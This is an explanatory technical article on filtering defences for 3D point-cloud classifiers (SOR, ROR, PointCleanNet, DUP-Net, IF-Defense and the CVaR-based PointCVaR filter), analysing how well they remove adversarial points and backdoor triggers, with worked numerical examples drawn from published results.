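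The two papers' success rates are not directly comparable, but no network resists either poison-label attack, and DGCNN is as easy to backdoor as PointNet. PCBA barely affects clean accuracy, which is unsurprising because it alters only 15 samples.

### Why 4.1% accuracy means almost complete success

In the PointCVaR tests by Li and colleagues, PointNet's accuracy under the poison-label attack on ModelNet40 was 4.1% without a filter. As the first section showed, this is the accuracy expected if the trigger always worked and 100 of the 2,468 test objects belonged to the target class. Class sizes and the results for other networks suggest that both conditions held.

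A classifier that always output the target class would be right 2.5% of the time if ModelNet40's 40 classes were the same size, but their sizes are far from equal. The trigger in the PointCVaR tests comes from *PointBA*, where the target was "toilet", which Xiang, Qi and Li list among the ten largest classes. An accuracy of 4.1% on 2,468 test objects means 100 to 102 correct labels. If the PointCVaR tests used the same target and the test set has 100 toilets, at most two of the other 2,368 objects got the right label.

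The figures for other networks support this reading. PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and GDANet all scored 4.1%, and all four scored 10.0% on ShapeNet, or about 287 of 2,874 objects. Networks with such different designs are unlikely to make the same number of ordinary errors, but they would get identical scores if each gave every object the target label.

The clean-label attack is only partly successful, so its accuracy takes more work to interpret. PointNet scored 39.2% on ModelNet40. Suppose that the target class makes up 4.1% of the test set, that the trigger works on 57% of the other objects, and that PointNet labels 85% of the rest correctly. Accuracy is then

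$$4.1\% + 95.9\% \times 0.43 \times 0.85 \approx 39.2\%.$$

The assumed success rate of 57% and clean accuracy of 85% are close to the 56.8% and 84.6% that *PointBA* reports for this network. The agreement may be partly luck, because it does not hold on ShapeNet. There, an accuracy of 34.7% implies that the trigger worked on about 72% of the other objects, but *PointBA* reports a success rate of 48.3%.

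### How trigger points differ from ordinary outliers

Global noise and a backdoor trigger can reduce PointNet's accuracy to almost the same level (5.4% and 4.1%), but their points are arranged differently. Global noise is scattered throughout the unit sphere, while a trigger of radius 0.05 takes up 1/8,000 of that volume. The trigger's points are close together, like points on a real surface, so a filter that removes isolated points may keep them. Adversarial points can also form clusters, but the attacker computes new positions for them in each cloud, whereas a trigger stays in roughly the same place.

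Trigger points also have little effect on a classifier that never saw them in training. When Xiang and colleagues chose the positions, they required one added point to raise the substitute classifier's average probability for the target class by only about two percentage points. Adding the rest of the cluster would probably not raise it much further in PointNet, because neighbouring points have similar features and max pooling keeps only the largest value. A clean PointNet would therefore still label most triggered objects correctly, and a filter that scores points by their influence on a separate clean classifier may miss the trigger.

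Because trigger points are similar to each other, a filter that deletes only some of them may also fail to restore the correct label. In the toy network from the first section, the chair score was 0.9 and the lamp score 0.7. Suppose a trigger adds three points whose lamp features are 1.20, 1.19 and 1.18. Deleting the first point lowers the lamp score only to 1.19, and deleting the second as well lowers it to 1.18, both still above the chair score. The label returns to "chair" only when all three points are gone.

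Very small triggers can also work. Li and colleagues report comparable results for PointBA with a single-point trigger. Xiang and colleagues reduced the cluster to five points and then kept a random half of each cloud, as their classifiers normally do. This sampling removes all five trigger points from only about one cloud in 32, and the three attacks they tested this way still succeeded more than 80% of the time. A filter may therefore have almost no effect on an attack even if it removes most of the trigger.

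## Filters that judge points by geometry alone

A geometric filter runs before the classifier and uses only the coordinates of the points. It takes little compute and works with any classifier, including one that contains a backdoor. But it can find only points whose position or spacing is unusual.

### Random sampling, ROR and SOR

Random sampling deletes points without checking whether they are outliers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) delete 500 of 1,024 points this way in *DUP-Net*. An object is usually still recognisable from half its points, but an attack that depends on a precise combination of points often fails when some are missing.

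Radius outlier removal (ROR) deletes any point that has fewer than $n$ other points within a fixed distance $r$. In the PointCVaR tests, Li and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1 and $n$ to 4.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) compares each point's spacing with the average for the same cloud:

1. For each point $x_i$, compute $d_i$, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all these averages.
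3. Keep the points whose average is below a threshold, and delete the rest:

$$X'=\{x_i : d_i<\bar d+\alpha\sigma\},\qquad d_i=\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in \mathrm{knn}(x_i,k)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Zhou and colleagues chose $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$, and later papers have often kept these values. The original paper describes trimming points on both sides of the mean, but its formula and algorithm delete only points that are too far from their neighbours.

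Because the threshold depends on the cloud itself, SOR deletes points from almost every cloud. If the $d_i$ followed a normal distribution, about 14% of the points would exceed the threshold at $\alpha=1.1$, even with no outliers present. This loss reduces PointNet's accuracy only slightly. When Zhou and colleagues added SOR, accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds fell from 88.3% to 86.5%.

Outliers also raise SOR's threshold. If 1,000 surface points have a $d_i$ of 0.04 and 10 outliers have a $d_i$ of 0.4, the threshold is 0.08 and SOR deletes all ten outliers. With 300 such outliers, the threshold rises to 0.29, so SOR would keep another outlier with a $d_i$ of 0.25. ROR avoids this problem because its threshold is fixed.

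Li and colleagues tested all three filters with PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Accuracy (%) after filtering | Global noise | Local noise | Added points, Chamfer-limited | Added objects | Added clusters | Poison-label trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.4 | 52.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Random sampling | 8.4 | 52.6 | 77.9 | 30.1 | 45.1 | 4.1 |
| ROR | 82.1 | 64.7 | 81.9 | 35.0 | 59.4 | 4.1 |
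| SOR | 72.3 | 65.7 | 84.9 | 36.9 | 63.9 | 4.1 |

SOR does best against the Chamfer-limited attack, which tends to leave a few isolated points. But random sampling, which does not test for outliers, reaches 77.9% against the same attack, so SOR probably owes much of its success to the attack being fragile. Added objects are harder to remove because they are compact shapes whose points have close neighbours.

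Under global noise, ROR beats SOR by almost ten percentage points, as expected from the rising threshold. SOR does better with DGCNN, PCT and GDANet, giving 85.9% to 88.3% compared with 82.7% to 83.6% for ROR. These networks were already much less sensitive to global noise than PointNet, so a few remaining outliers may harm them less.

None of the three filters has any effect on the trigger, which still works almost every time.

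### Why SOR keeps a dense trigger

Whether SOR deletes a cluster depends on $k$. In this example, 993 points lie at random on the surface of a ball one unit across, which just fits the unit cube that PointBA uses. The other 31 points (3% of 1,024) lie at random on a sphere of radius 0.05 centred on a corner of the cube, 0.37 from the ball. Standard formulas for random points on a sphere give the approximate averages below, with $\alpha=1$.

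| $k$ | Average $d_i$ on the ball | Average $d_i$ in the trigger | SOR threshold | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.049 | kept |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.131 | kept |
| 40 | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.148 | mostly kept |
| 65 | 0.172 | 0.249 | 0.192 | deleted |

Up to $k=30$, all the nearest neighbours of a trigger point belong to the trigger, so their distances are small and $d_i$ does not depend on how far away the object is. From $k=31$ on, the neighbours must include points on the ball, which are more than 0.3 away, so the average rises quickly.

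A $k$ only slightly above the cluster size isn't enough, as the row for 40 shows. PointBA allows triggers of up to 51 points. A trigger that large would have an average of only 0.14 at $k=65$, so SOR would keep it.

The supplement to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a 2026 paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, reports a test of this kind with $k$ from 2 to 65 and $\alpha=1$. At $k=65$, the success rate of PointBA's sphere trigger against DGCNN on ModelNet40 fell to 50.51%.

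The rate changed in the direction the calculation suggests, but deleting the whole trigger from every cloud should have brought it close to zero. Real objects are less regular than a ball. Thin legs and sharp corners make the $d_i$ more variable, which raises the threshold, and the corner of a table top may lie right beside the trigger. With a large $k$, SOR may also delete a small genuine part that sticks out from the object, such as the handle of a cup.

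Deleting points that are too close together could also catch a dense trigger, but PCBA's density-matched clusters got past a detector that did this.

Other networks recover somewhat better than PointNet from the poison-label trigger. These are the results of Li and colleagues on ModelNet40:

| Accuracy (%) with the poison-label trigger | DGCNN | PCT | GDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
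| Random sampling | 61.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| ROR | 4.1 | 48.1 | 8.8 |
| SOR | 14.6 | 55.0 | 37.3 |

Surprisingly, deleting points at random works better than removing outliers. This is probably because these three networks compute features from neighbourhoods of points, so their backdoors may depend on how densely the trigger's points are packed. Random sampling thins the trigger and changes those features. PointNet doesn't use neighbourhoods, so one or two surviving trigger points may be enough to activate its backdoor.

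The ROR results also suggest that these backdoors depend on more than the presence of the trigger. A sphere of radius 0.05 is 0.1 across, so every trigger point has all the others within ROR's radius of 0.1. If the tests used PointBA's scale, ROR could not have deleted any trigger points. PCT's accuracy still rose to 48.1%, so in that case losing genuine points, or having fewer points in total, must have disturbed the backdoor.

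Defending such networks with random sampling makes them much less accurate on clean clouds. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, found that it lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 91.5% to 81.3%, while SOR lowered it only to 88.6%.

### PointCleanNet, a learned filter

A filter can also learn to recognise outliers from examples. *PointCleanNet* (Rakotosaona, La Barbera and colleagues, 2019) trains two networks to clean dense 3D scans. The first network takes the patch of the cloud around each point, with a radius of 5% of the diagonal of the object's bounding box, and outputs the probability that the central point is an outlier. The filter deletes the point if this probability exceeds 0.5. The second network estimates how far and in which direction to move each remaining point to place it on the surface. Repeating this second step reduces the remaining noise, with a small correction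 each time to keep the cloud from shrinking.

Because the networks work on patches, they need few training objects. Rakotosaona and colleagues used 18 shapes and turned between 10% and 90% of the points in each cloud into outliers by adding large random displacements. The user doesn't have to choose $k$ or a threshold for each kind of scan. But the method needs training clouds with every outlier labelled, and Rakotosaona and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to work on noise very different from the training noise.

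Li and colleagues retrained the outlier network for their own tests. With PointNet on ModelNet40, it reached 48.2% accuracy against added objects, better than SOR's 36.9%. It did worse than SOR on global noise (45.6%) and on the Chamfer-limited attack (57.0%). With the poison-label trigger, accuracy was 4.1%.

The low density of the test clouds may explain some of this. PointCleanNet was designed for clouds of around 100,000 points. At that density, a patch on the ball in the example above would contain about 750 points, but with only 993 points on the whole ball, it would contain seven. Seven points are too few to show much of a surface's shape. A patch centred on a trigger point would contain about 22 other trigger points, so the trigger would look like the best-sampled piece of surface in the cloud.

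### Filtering and then rebuilding

Filters that only delete points cannot repair a cloud from which an attacker has removed some, so DUP-Net adds a second stage. After SOR removes outliers, PU-Net, a neural network trained on patches of 3D models, generates a denser, more even cloud of 2,048 points. Zhou and colleagues reason that an attack pushes points off the surfaces where natural clouds lie, and that a network trained on natural surfaces will pull them back.

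Their tests with PointNet on ModelNet40 measured the two stages separately and together. When the attack moved points, accuracy was 0.7% without a defence, 81.4% with SOR alone, 23.9% with PU-Net alone and 84.5% with both, so SOR accounted for nearly all of the recovery. When the attack dropped 200 points, accuracy was 39.1% without a defence, 36.8% with SOR alone, 48.1% with PU-Net alone and 43.7% with both. Here SOR slightly lowered accuracy because it deleted still more of the object.

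In these tests, PointNet with random sampling reached 92.4% accuracy on clouds to which an attacker had added three objects, but only 83.0% on clean clouds. A filter can't make attacked clouds easier to classify than clean ones, so the attacked clouds probably came from easier classes. Li and colleagues measured 30.1% accuracy for random sampling against added objects. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) identifies inconsistent testing as a general problem: papers differ in datasets, attacker capabilities and limits on how much an attacker can change a cloud, and often test a defence against only a few early attacks.

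IF-Defense, by Wu and colleagues, replaces upsampling with an estimate of the object's surface. After SOR, a network trained on clean clouds converts the cloud into an implicit function, which gives the probability that a given position in space lies inside the object. The surface is where this probability crosses a set value, here 0.2.

The simplest way to use the function would be to build a mesh of the surface and sample new points from it. In one example this lost the legs of a chair, and PointNet labelled the result a monitor. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the existing points and move them in 200 small steps to reduce

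$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_G+\lambda\mathcal L_D.$$

The term $\mathcal L_G$ is small when the points lie on the estimated surface, and $\mathcal L_D$ is small when they are not crowded together. Where the network has missed a part, such as the chair's legs, the function is nearly flat, so $\mathcal L_G$ has almost no effect and the points there stay roughly where they were. A weight of $\lambda=500$ worked best in most cases.

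Wu and colleagues compared the defences on ModelNet40, against attackers who did not know about them:

| Accuracy (%) | PointNet: clean | Points added | 200 dropped | DGCNN: clean | Points added | 200 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.4 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 91.5 | 1.5 | 55.1 |
| SOR | 87.9 | 82.6 | 42.6 | 88.6 | 72.5 | 59.4 |
| DUP-Net | 87.8 | 83.6 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
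| IF-Defense | 87.6 | 86.8 | 64.6 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 73.2 |

The added points come from the Chamfer-limited attack. Rebuilding improves little on SOR for PointNet under this attack, since deleting the outliers repairs most of the damage. Rebuilding helps more when points are missing or have slid along the surface. For PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to neighbouring points, SOR reached 26.1% and IF-Defense 81.1% against an attack that slides points along the surface.

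DUP-Net greatly reduces DGCNN's accuracy even on clean clouds, because it makes the cloud much denser and so changes every neighbourhood that the network learned from. IF-Defense avoids this by keeping the original number of points. Its results also benefited because Wu and colleagues evaluated it on classifiers trained on both clean and rebuilt clouds. With classifiers trained only on clean clouds, IF-Defense lowered clean accuracy by up to five percentage points.

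A defence can also reduce accuracy under attack. Zhou and colleagues computed a point-moving attack on PointNet and transferred it to DGCNN. The attack barely affected DGCNN, which scored 91.2%, but adding their defence, DUP-Net, reduced this to 40.7%. They concluded that DUP-Net is suitable only against white-box attacks.

### When the attacker knows about the filter

Zhou and colleagues present SOR's lack of a usable gradient as an advantage. Attacks work by following gradients, but SOR simply keeps or deletes each point. Moving a point slightly usually doesn't change that decision, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold the decision changes abruptly, so the gradient is undefined. An attacker therefore can't use SOR's gradient to work out how to avoid deletion.

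To support the claim, they trained a PointNet that randomly dropped points inside the network, as a differentiable substitute for SOR. The attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. The substitute therefore offered no protection, but this result doesn't show that attackers cannot work around SOR itself.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested that directly. They ran attacks on DUP-Net that took successively more of the defence into account:

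| Attack designed for | DUP-Net's accuracy (%) | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet alone | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the upsampler | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| PointNet, the upsampler and SOR | 0.0 | 1.62 |

The first row matches the result that Zhou and colleagues published. In the last row, the attack succeeded every time. The defence forced the attack to change the clouds about twice as much, though Sun and colleagues judged the altered clouds almost indistinguishable from the originals by eye. A different kind of attack, which moved each coordinate by no more than 0.01, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. They attribute this to the upsampler, which was sensitive to small changes spread over all the points.

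SOR protects less than its missing gradient suggests because it leaves the points it keeps unchanged. The next stage responds to those points as if there were no filter, and its gradients are still available. Nothing in SOR is secret or random, so an attacker who knows the settings can calculate which points will survive. The missing gradient hides only the effect of a point crossing the removal threshold. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, meaning that the defence makes the usual search for adversarial clouds fail even though such clouds still exist.

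Ma, Meng and colleagues designed an attack specifically against SOR in *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense* (2020). Naderi and Bajić describe it as a standard gradient attack modified to make the altered clouds more resistant to the filter. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports that the attack succeeds in 97.9% of cases on ModelNet40 and 98.1% on ScanObjectNN with SOR in place.

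That comparison covers nine other attacks, which succeed in 89.2% to 99.1% of cases despite SOR. The lowest rate is for the 2018 attack of Xiang, Qi and Li on ModelNet40. Wu and colleagues had found that PointNet with SOR correctly classified 82.8% of the clouds from the point-moving version of this attack, so the two tests must have used different settings. Wu and colleagues assigned each cloud a random target class, which makes the attack harder than if any wrong label counted as success.

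An attacker may not need to target the filter. When Liu and colleagues put SOR with $k=10$ and $\alpha=1$ in front of PointNet, one of their deformation attacks still succeeded 84.7% of the time, down from 99.9%, while the success rate of an attack that scattered small changes over the cloud fell from 100% to 49.3%. Stricter filtering didn't solve the problem, because once it removed nearly half of the points, PointNet misclassified more than 20% of clean clouds. Qi and colleagues lost much less accuracy when they halved their clouds, presumably because they chose which points to keep without favouring the densest parts of the object.

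IF-Defense has held up better than DUP-Net, but it has faced a weaker test. Wu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that distorts the implicit function, and accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 65.9% on four networks. Because they couldn't differentiate through SOR or the 200 steps that move the points, their attack did not target the classifier's final output. The adaptive attacks on DUP-Net did, so an equally thorough attack on IF-Defense might well reduce its accuracy further.

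Researchers still use SOR despite this. *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024) notes that SOR obfuscates gradients and that both DUP-Net and IF-Defense build on it. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* still counts SOR and DUP-Net among the mainstream defences, but uses them to test new attacks. In 2026, Alonso and colleagues reported results with and without SOR, using the 2018 settings of $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. With those settings, SOR is a reasonable check for isolated adversarial points but a poor one for backdoors, because each point in a trigger of even a few closely packed points has two near neighbours.

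## How PointCVaR scores each point's risk and chooses which to delete

PointCVaR ranks points by how strongly the classifier's output depends on them, so having near neighbours does not by itself protect a trigger's points from deletion. The filter runs the classifier on the suspect cloud, calculates a risk for every point, deletes the small share of points with the highest risks and runs the same classifier on the rest. Unlike PointCleanNet, it needs no training of its own and no labelled examples of noise, but it does need the classifier's parameters because the risks are gradients.

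### Gradients as a measure of importance

An obvious way to test whether part of an input matters is to remove it and see how the classifier's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for images by covering parts of a picture. The same test on a cloud of 1,024 points would take 1,024 runs of the classifier, each with one point removed, and would miss points that matter only in combination. Testing every combination is impossible because the number of combinations doubles with each extra point.

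Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass through the network yields them for all the points. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to compute a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that influence the score for a given class. The maps located objects well enough to be the starting point for a program that outlines them, and no separate network had to be trained for the task.

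Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to point clouds in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*. They define a point's contribution as how much the loss for the correct label rises when the point is missing. Deletion has no gradient, because a point is either there or not, so they approximate it by gradually moving the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it reveals little about the object's shape. To test this approximation, they chose 100 of 1,024 points and either deleted them or moved them to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of cases.

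With $r_i$ as the point's distance from the centre and $\mathcal L$ as the loss, the score in their experiments is

$$s_i=-\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{2}.$$

A positive score means moving the point inwards would raise the loss, so the point supports the correct label, while a negative score means the point counts against it. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the 200 highest-scoring points from each ModelNet40 cloud, PointNet's accuracy fell to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after 200 random deletions. Their best method of choosing among PointNet's critical points reduced accuracy only to 58.1%, so the size of the gradient contains information that the list of critical points lacks.

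They also found that deleting points with negative scores improved recognition. This works almost like a filter, but the scores depend on the correct label, which is not available when filtering.

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) built a defence that does not need the label. For each point, it calculates the gradient of every class score and takes the largest, then deletes the 100 points with the highest values. The defence assumes that points moved by an attacker have large gradients, an assumption they call crude. They tested it with PointNet on 16 ModelNet40 classes that are easy to tell apart, using clouds that the network had labelled correctly. Their most damaging attack caused errors on 74.2% of these clouds. Deleting high-gradient points reduced the error rate to 19.9%, and a geometric filter much like SOR reduced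 it to 16.2%. The gradient filter caused errors on 0.7% of clean clouds, and the geometric filter on 2.6%.

In these results, gradients look useful but no better than geometry against moved points. This is partly because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and deleting a point is a large one. In the toy classifier from the first section, point A supplies the chair score of 0.9 and point B supplies the lamp score of 0.7. A small increase in either value raises its score by the same amount, so A and B have gradients of the same size. But deleting A lowers the chair score by 0.5, while deleting B lowers the lamp score by only 0.1, because point D then supplies a lamp score of 0.6.

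D has a gradient of zero because it supplies no maximum, but it would gain a nonzero gradient as soon as B was deleted. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect in real networks, where max pooling gives every unselected point a zero gradient and selects other points once the first ones are deleted. They consider this an advantage for the defence, because the newly selected points are usually genuine and still describe the object's shape. It is less desirable when those points belong to the attacker.

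### The risk of a single point

Li and colleagues start with a scoring function $S$, a single number computed from the cloud and the classifier's output. Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be the features of point $i$ after layer $l$ of the network, with layer 0 standing for the coordinates themselves. The point's risk in that layer is the length of its gradient:

$$r_i^{(l)}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i^{(l)}}\right\rVert_2$$

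Taking the length of the gradient discards its direction. A point that strongly supports the right label therefore gets the same risk score as one that supports the wrong label equally strongly, and the filter will delete either. Zheng and colleagues could use the sign of the gradient to separate the two cases because they knew the correct label.

PointCVaR uses only layers in which each point has its own features. In PointNet, these are the coordinates and the layers before max pooling. PointNet++ would be harder to handle because its features describe whole regions after the first grouping. Li and colleagues did not test PointCVaR on it.

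Gradients in different layers can differ greatly in scale, so a plain average would mostly reflect the layer with the largest numbers. Li and colleagues divide each layer's risks by the overall length of that layer's gradient and then average over the $L'$ layers:

$$r_i=\frac1{L'}\sum_{l}\frac{r_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \bigl(r_j^{(l)}\bigr)^2}}$$

For example, in a cloud of three points with two layers, the overall length is 5 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

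| Point | Layer 1, raw | Layer 2, raw | Layer 1, normalised | Layer 2, normalised | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| R | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Q would rank first on the raw numbers, with R far behind, but after normalisation P ranks first because it matters in both layers. Li and colleagues used several layers because earlier work on images had detected noise well by combining detectors attached to different layers of a network.

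The scoring function has two parts:

$$S=S_c+\lambda S_g,\qquad S_c=-\ln p_{\hat y}$$

The classification score $S_c$ is the cross-entropy loss for the class $\hat y$ that the classifier predicts, where $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability it gives to that class. Under an attack this label is probably wrong, but the error has a limited effect on the risks. With only two classes, every point would keep the same risk in the feature layers, because switching labels would change only the gradient's sign and overall scale. Taking the gradient's length discards the sign, and normalisation removes the scale. With 40 classes the choice of label has some effect, because the gradient then compares the chosen class with all the others, weighted by their probabilities.

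Adding the stray point from the first section makes the toy classifier predict "lamp" with 57% probability. The stray point and A, a genuine point on the chair, then each have a raw risk of 0.43 and a normalised risk of 0.71, while the other three points have zero risk.

An outlier has a high risk when it supplies the maximum for many features. In the last PointNet layer before pooling, a point's gradient is zero for every feature whose maximum comes from another point. If all 1,024 pooled features affect $S$ equally, a point that supplies $m$ of them has a normalised risk of $\sqrt{m/1024}$. A stray point in empty space that supplies 200 features then has a risk of 0.44, seven times the risk of about 0.06 for a genuine critical point that supplies four.

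The geometric score $S_g$ measures how unevenly the points are spaced. It uses the same quantity as SOR, the average distance $d_i$ from each point to its nearest neighbours:

$$S_g=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Li and colleagues call this the variance of $d_i$, but the square root makes it the standard deviation. They set its weight $\lambda$ to 1.

A point affects $S_g$ in proportion to how far its $d_i$ is from the mean. In the earlier SOR example, $d_i$ was 0.04 for the 1,000 surface points and 0.4 for the ten outliers. The mean is 0.0436, so each outlier is 100 times further from it than a surface point is. The directions of a point's neighbours add to this difference. A surface point has neighbours on several sides, so moving it brings it closer to some and further from others. An isolated outlier's neighbours may all lie in roughly the same direction, so moving it away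 from the object increases every distance. The geometric score is therefore good at detecting isolated points. It adds little for a dense trigger, because the $d_i$ of its points is below the mean but can't be far below it, since distances can't be negative.

$S_g$ depends only on coordinates, so it changes the risks only in layer 0. Its effect there depends on the classifier's confidence, because Li and colleagues add the two scores before normalising, and the gradient of $S_c$ shrinks as the predicted probability approaches one. With two classes and all else equal, that gradient is 500 times smaller at a probability of 99.9% than at 50%. For a very confident prediction, layer 0 would then rank points mostly by their spacing, and only the feature layers would show which points the classifier relies on. A working backdoor probably produces confident predictions, so the feature layers should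 be the ones that reveal it.

### Outliers and the tail of the distribution

Li and colleagues observe that most points in a cloud have low risk and a few have very high risk. Their central hypothesis is that outliers raise this upper tail of the risk distribution. They reason that a classifier trained on clean clouds has never seen such points, so they tend to disturb its output. They also cite earlier research on images, which found that input noise can grow as it passes through a network.

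The first reason does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoored classifier has seen the trigger in training. Trigger points should still have a high risk, because the classifier learned to respond to them.

To measure the tail, Li and colleagues borrow two quantities from finance, where an investor may care less about the average loss than about the size of a rare, very bad one. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest value that at least a share $\alpha$ of the risks do not exceed:

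$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\inf\{\gamma : P(R\le\gamma)\ge\alpha\}$$

VaR marks where the tail begins but does not depend on how high the risks in the tail are. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb E\bigl(R \mid R\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\bigr)$$

Suppose that ten points have these risks:

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.25, 0.40

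At level 0.8, VaR is 0.07, because eight of the ten risks are no higher than that. The worst 20% are the last two points, so CVaR is (0.25 + 0.40)/2 = 0.325. If the highest risk were 4 instead of 0.40, VaR would stay at 0.07 but CVaR would rise to 2.125.

With so few points, it matters whether the point that sits exactly at the threshold belongs to the tail. The paper's formula for a finite set of risks is

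$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{r_i\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha}\frac{r_i}{N}.$$

As printed, the formula counts the threshold point in full, so it sums three risks but divides by two, giving 0.72/2 = 0.36. Leaving that point out gives the correct value, 0.325. The difference is small for a cloud of 1,024 points unless the tail is very short, and it does not affect which points the filter deletes.

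The PointNet calculation above shows how one outlier can raise the average risk in the tail. Suppose a clean cloud has 256 critical points that each supply four pooled features. Each has a risk of 0.0625 in the last layer before pooling, so the ten highest risks, roughly the top 1%, average 0.0625. If a stray point then takes 200 of these features and leaves 206 of the original critical points with four each, the average of the top ten rises to 0.100, and the stray point accounts for the whole increase.

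A change in the overall level of risk can't produce such an increase, because normalisation makes the squared risks in each layer sum to one. Within a single layer, the tail can rise only if a few points account for a larger share of the gradient.

Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing CVaR at level 0.99 for clean clouds and noisy versions of the same clouds. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend to go in one direction. Every test gave a p-value below 0.01. This is good evidence that noise tends to raise CVaR, but with many pairs even a slight tendency can give such a p-value. The test also compares whole clouds, so it doesn't establish that the points in the tail are the outliers, as a filter requires. An outlier could, for instance, raise CVaR by making a few genuine points near it more influential. Only the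 results after deletion can show whether the points in the tail are the outliers.

### From an optimisation problem to a sort

If outliers raise the tail, deleting the points that make up the tail should remove outliers. Li and colleagues state this as a problem of choosing which risks $\hat{\mathcal R}$ to keep from the full set $\mathcal R$, with a minimum number $N_r$:

$$\min_{\hat{\mathcal R}\subseteq\mathcal R}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat{\mathcal R})\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\hat{\mathcal R}|\ge N_r$$

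In the example with ten points and $N_r=8$, the best choice is to delete the two points with risks of 0.25 and 0.40. The worst 20% of the remaining eight is 1.6 points, so the average counts the highest remaining risk, 0.07, in full and the next, 0.06, with a weight of 0.6. CVaR is then (0.07 + 0.6 × 0.06)/1.6, or about 0.066, compared with 0.325 before deletion.

This calculation assumes that the other eight risks stay the same, but each deletion changes the cloud, which changes the classifier's output and all the gradients. An exact solution would have to recompute the risks for every possible set of deleted points. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the risks stay roughly constant when the filter deletes only a small share of the cloud.

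With constant risks, each point needs only a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the filter keeps the point and 0 if it deletes it. The problem becomes

$$\min_{w}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w_1r_1,\dots,w_Nr_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\ge N_r,\ \ w_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

Deleted points stay in this list with a risk of zero, so the example now gives (0.06 + 0.07)/2 = 0.065 instead of 0.066.

CVaR is awkward to minimise because its definition contains VaR, which itself depends on the weights. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this obstacle in 2000, in their work on financial portfolios. They showed that CVaR is the smallest value that the following expression takes as $\zeta$ varies:

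$$F(\zeta)=\zeta+\frac1{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1N\,[r_i-\zeta]^+$$

Here $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so only risks above $\zeta$ contribute. As $\zeta$ rises, the first term grows at the same rate, and the second term shrinks at a rate equal to the share of risks above $\zeta$ divided by $1-\alpha$, because each of those risks exceeds $\zeta$ by less. $F$ therefore falls while that share is larger than $1-\alpha$ and rises once it is smaller. The minimum is where the worst $1-\alpha$ of the risks begins, which is VaR. At that point $F$ equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR within the tail, and that sum is CVaR.

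The ten risks at level 0.8 give these values:

| $\zeta$ | Sum of the excesses above $\zeta$ | $F(\zeta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.340 |
| 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.350 |

$F$ is flat between 0.07 and 0.25, because exactly two risks lie above any $\zeta$ in that range. Its minimum is 0.325, the correct CVaR.

Since $F$ contains no VaR, a program can search for $\zeta$ and the weights together. Two changes turn the task into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. One replaces each excess with an auxiliary variable $z_i$ that must be at least as large as the excess and at least zero. The other, the linear relaxation, allows the weights to take any value between 0 and 1:

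$$\min_{\zeta,w,z}\ \zeta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z_i}{N}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\ge N_r,\quad 0\le w_i\le1,\quad z_i\ge w_ir_i-\zeta,\quad z_i\ge0$$

The solution may then keep a fraction of a point. In the example, the six lowest-risk points get a weight of 1 and the other four get 0.89, 0.76, 0.21 and 0.13, so each of those four has a weighted risk of 0.053. A real cloud cannot contain part of a point, so Li and colleagues round the $N_r$ largest weights to 1 and the rest to 0. This deletes the points with risks of 0.25 and 0.40, as before.

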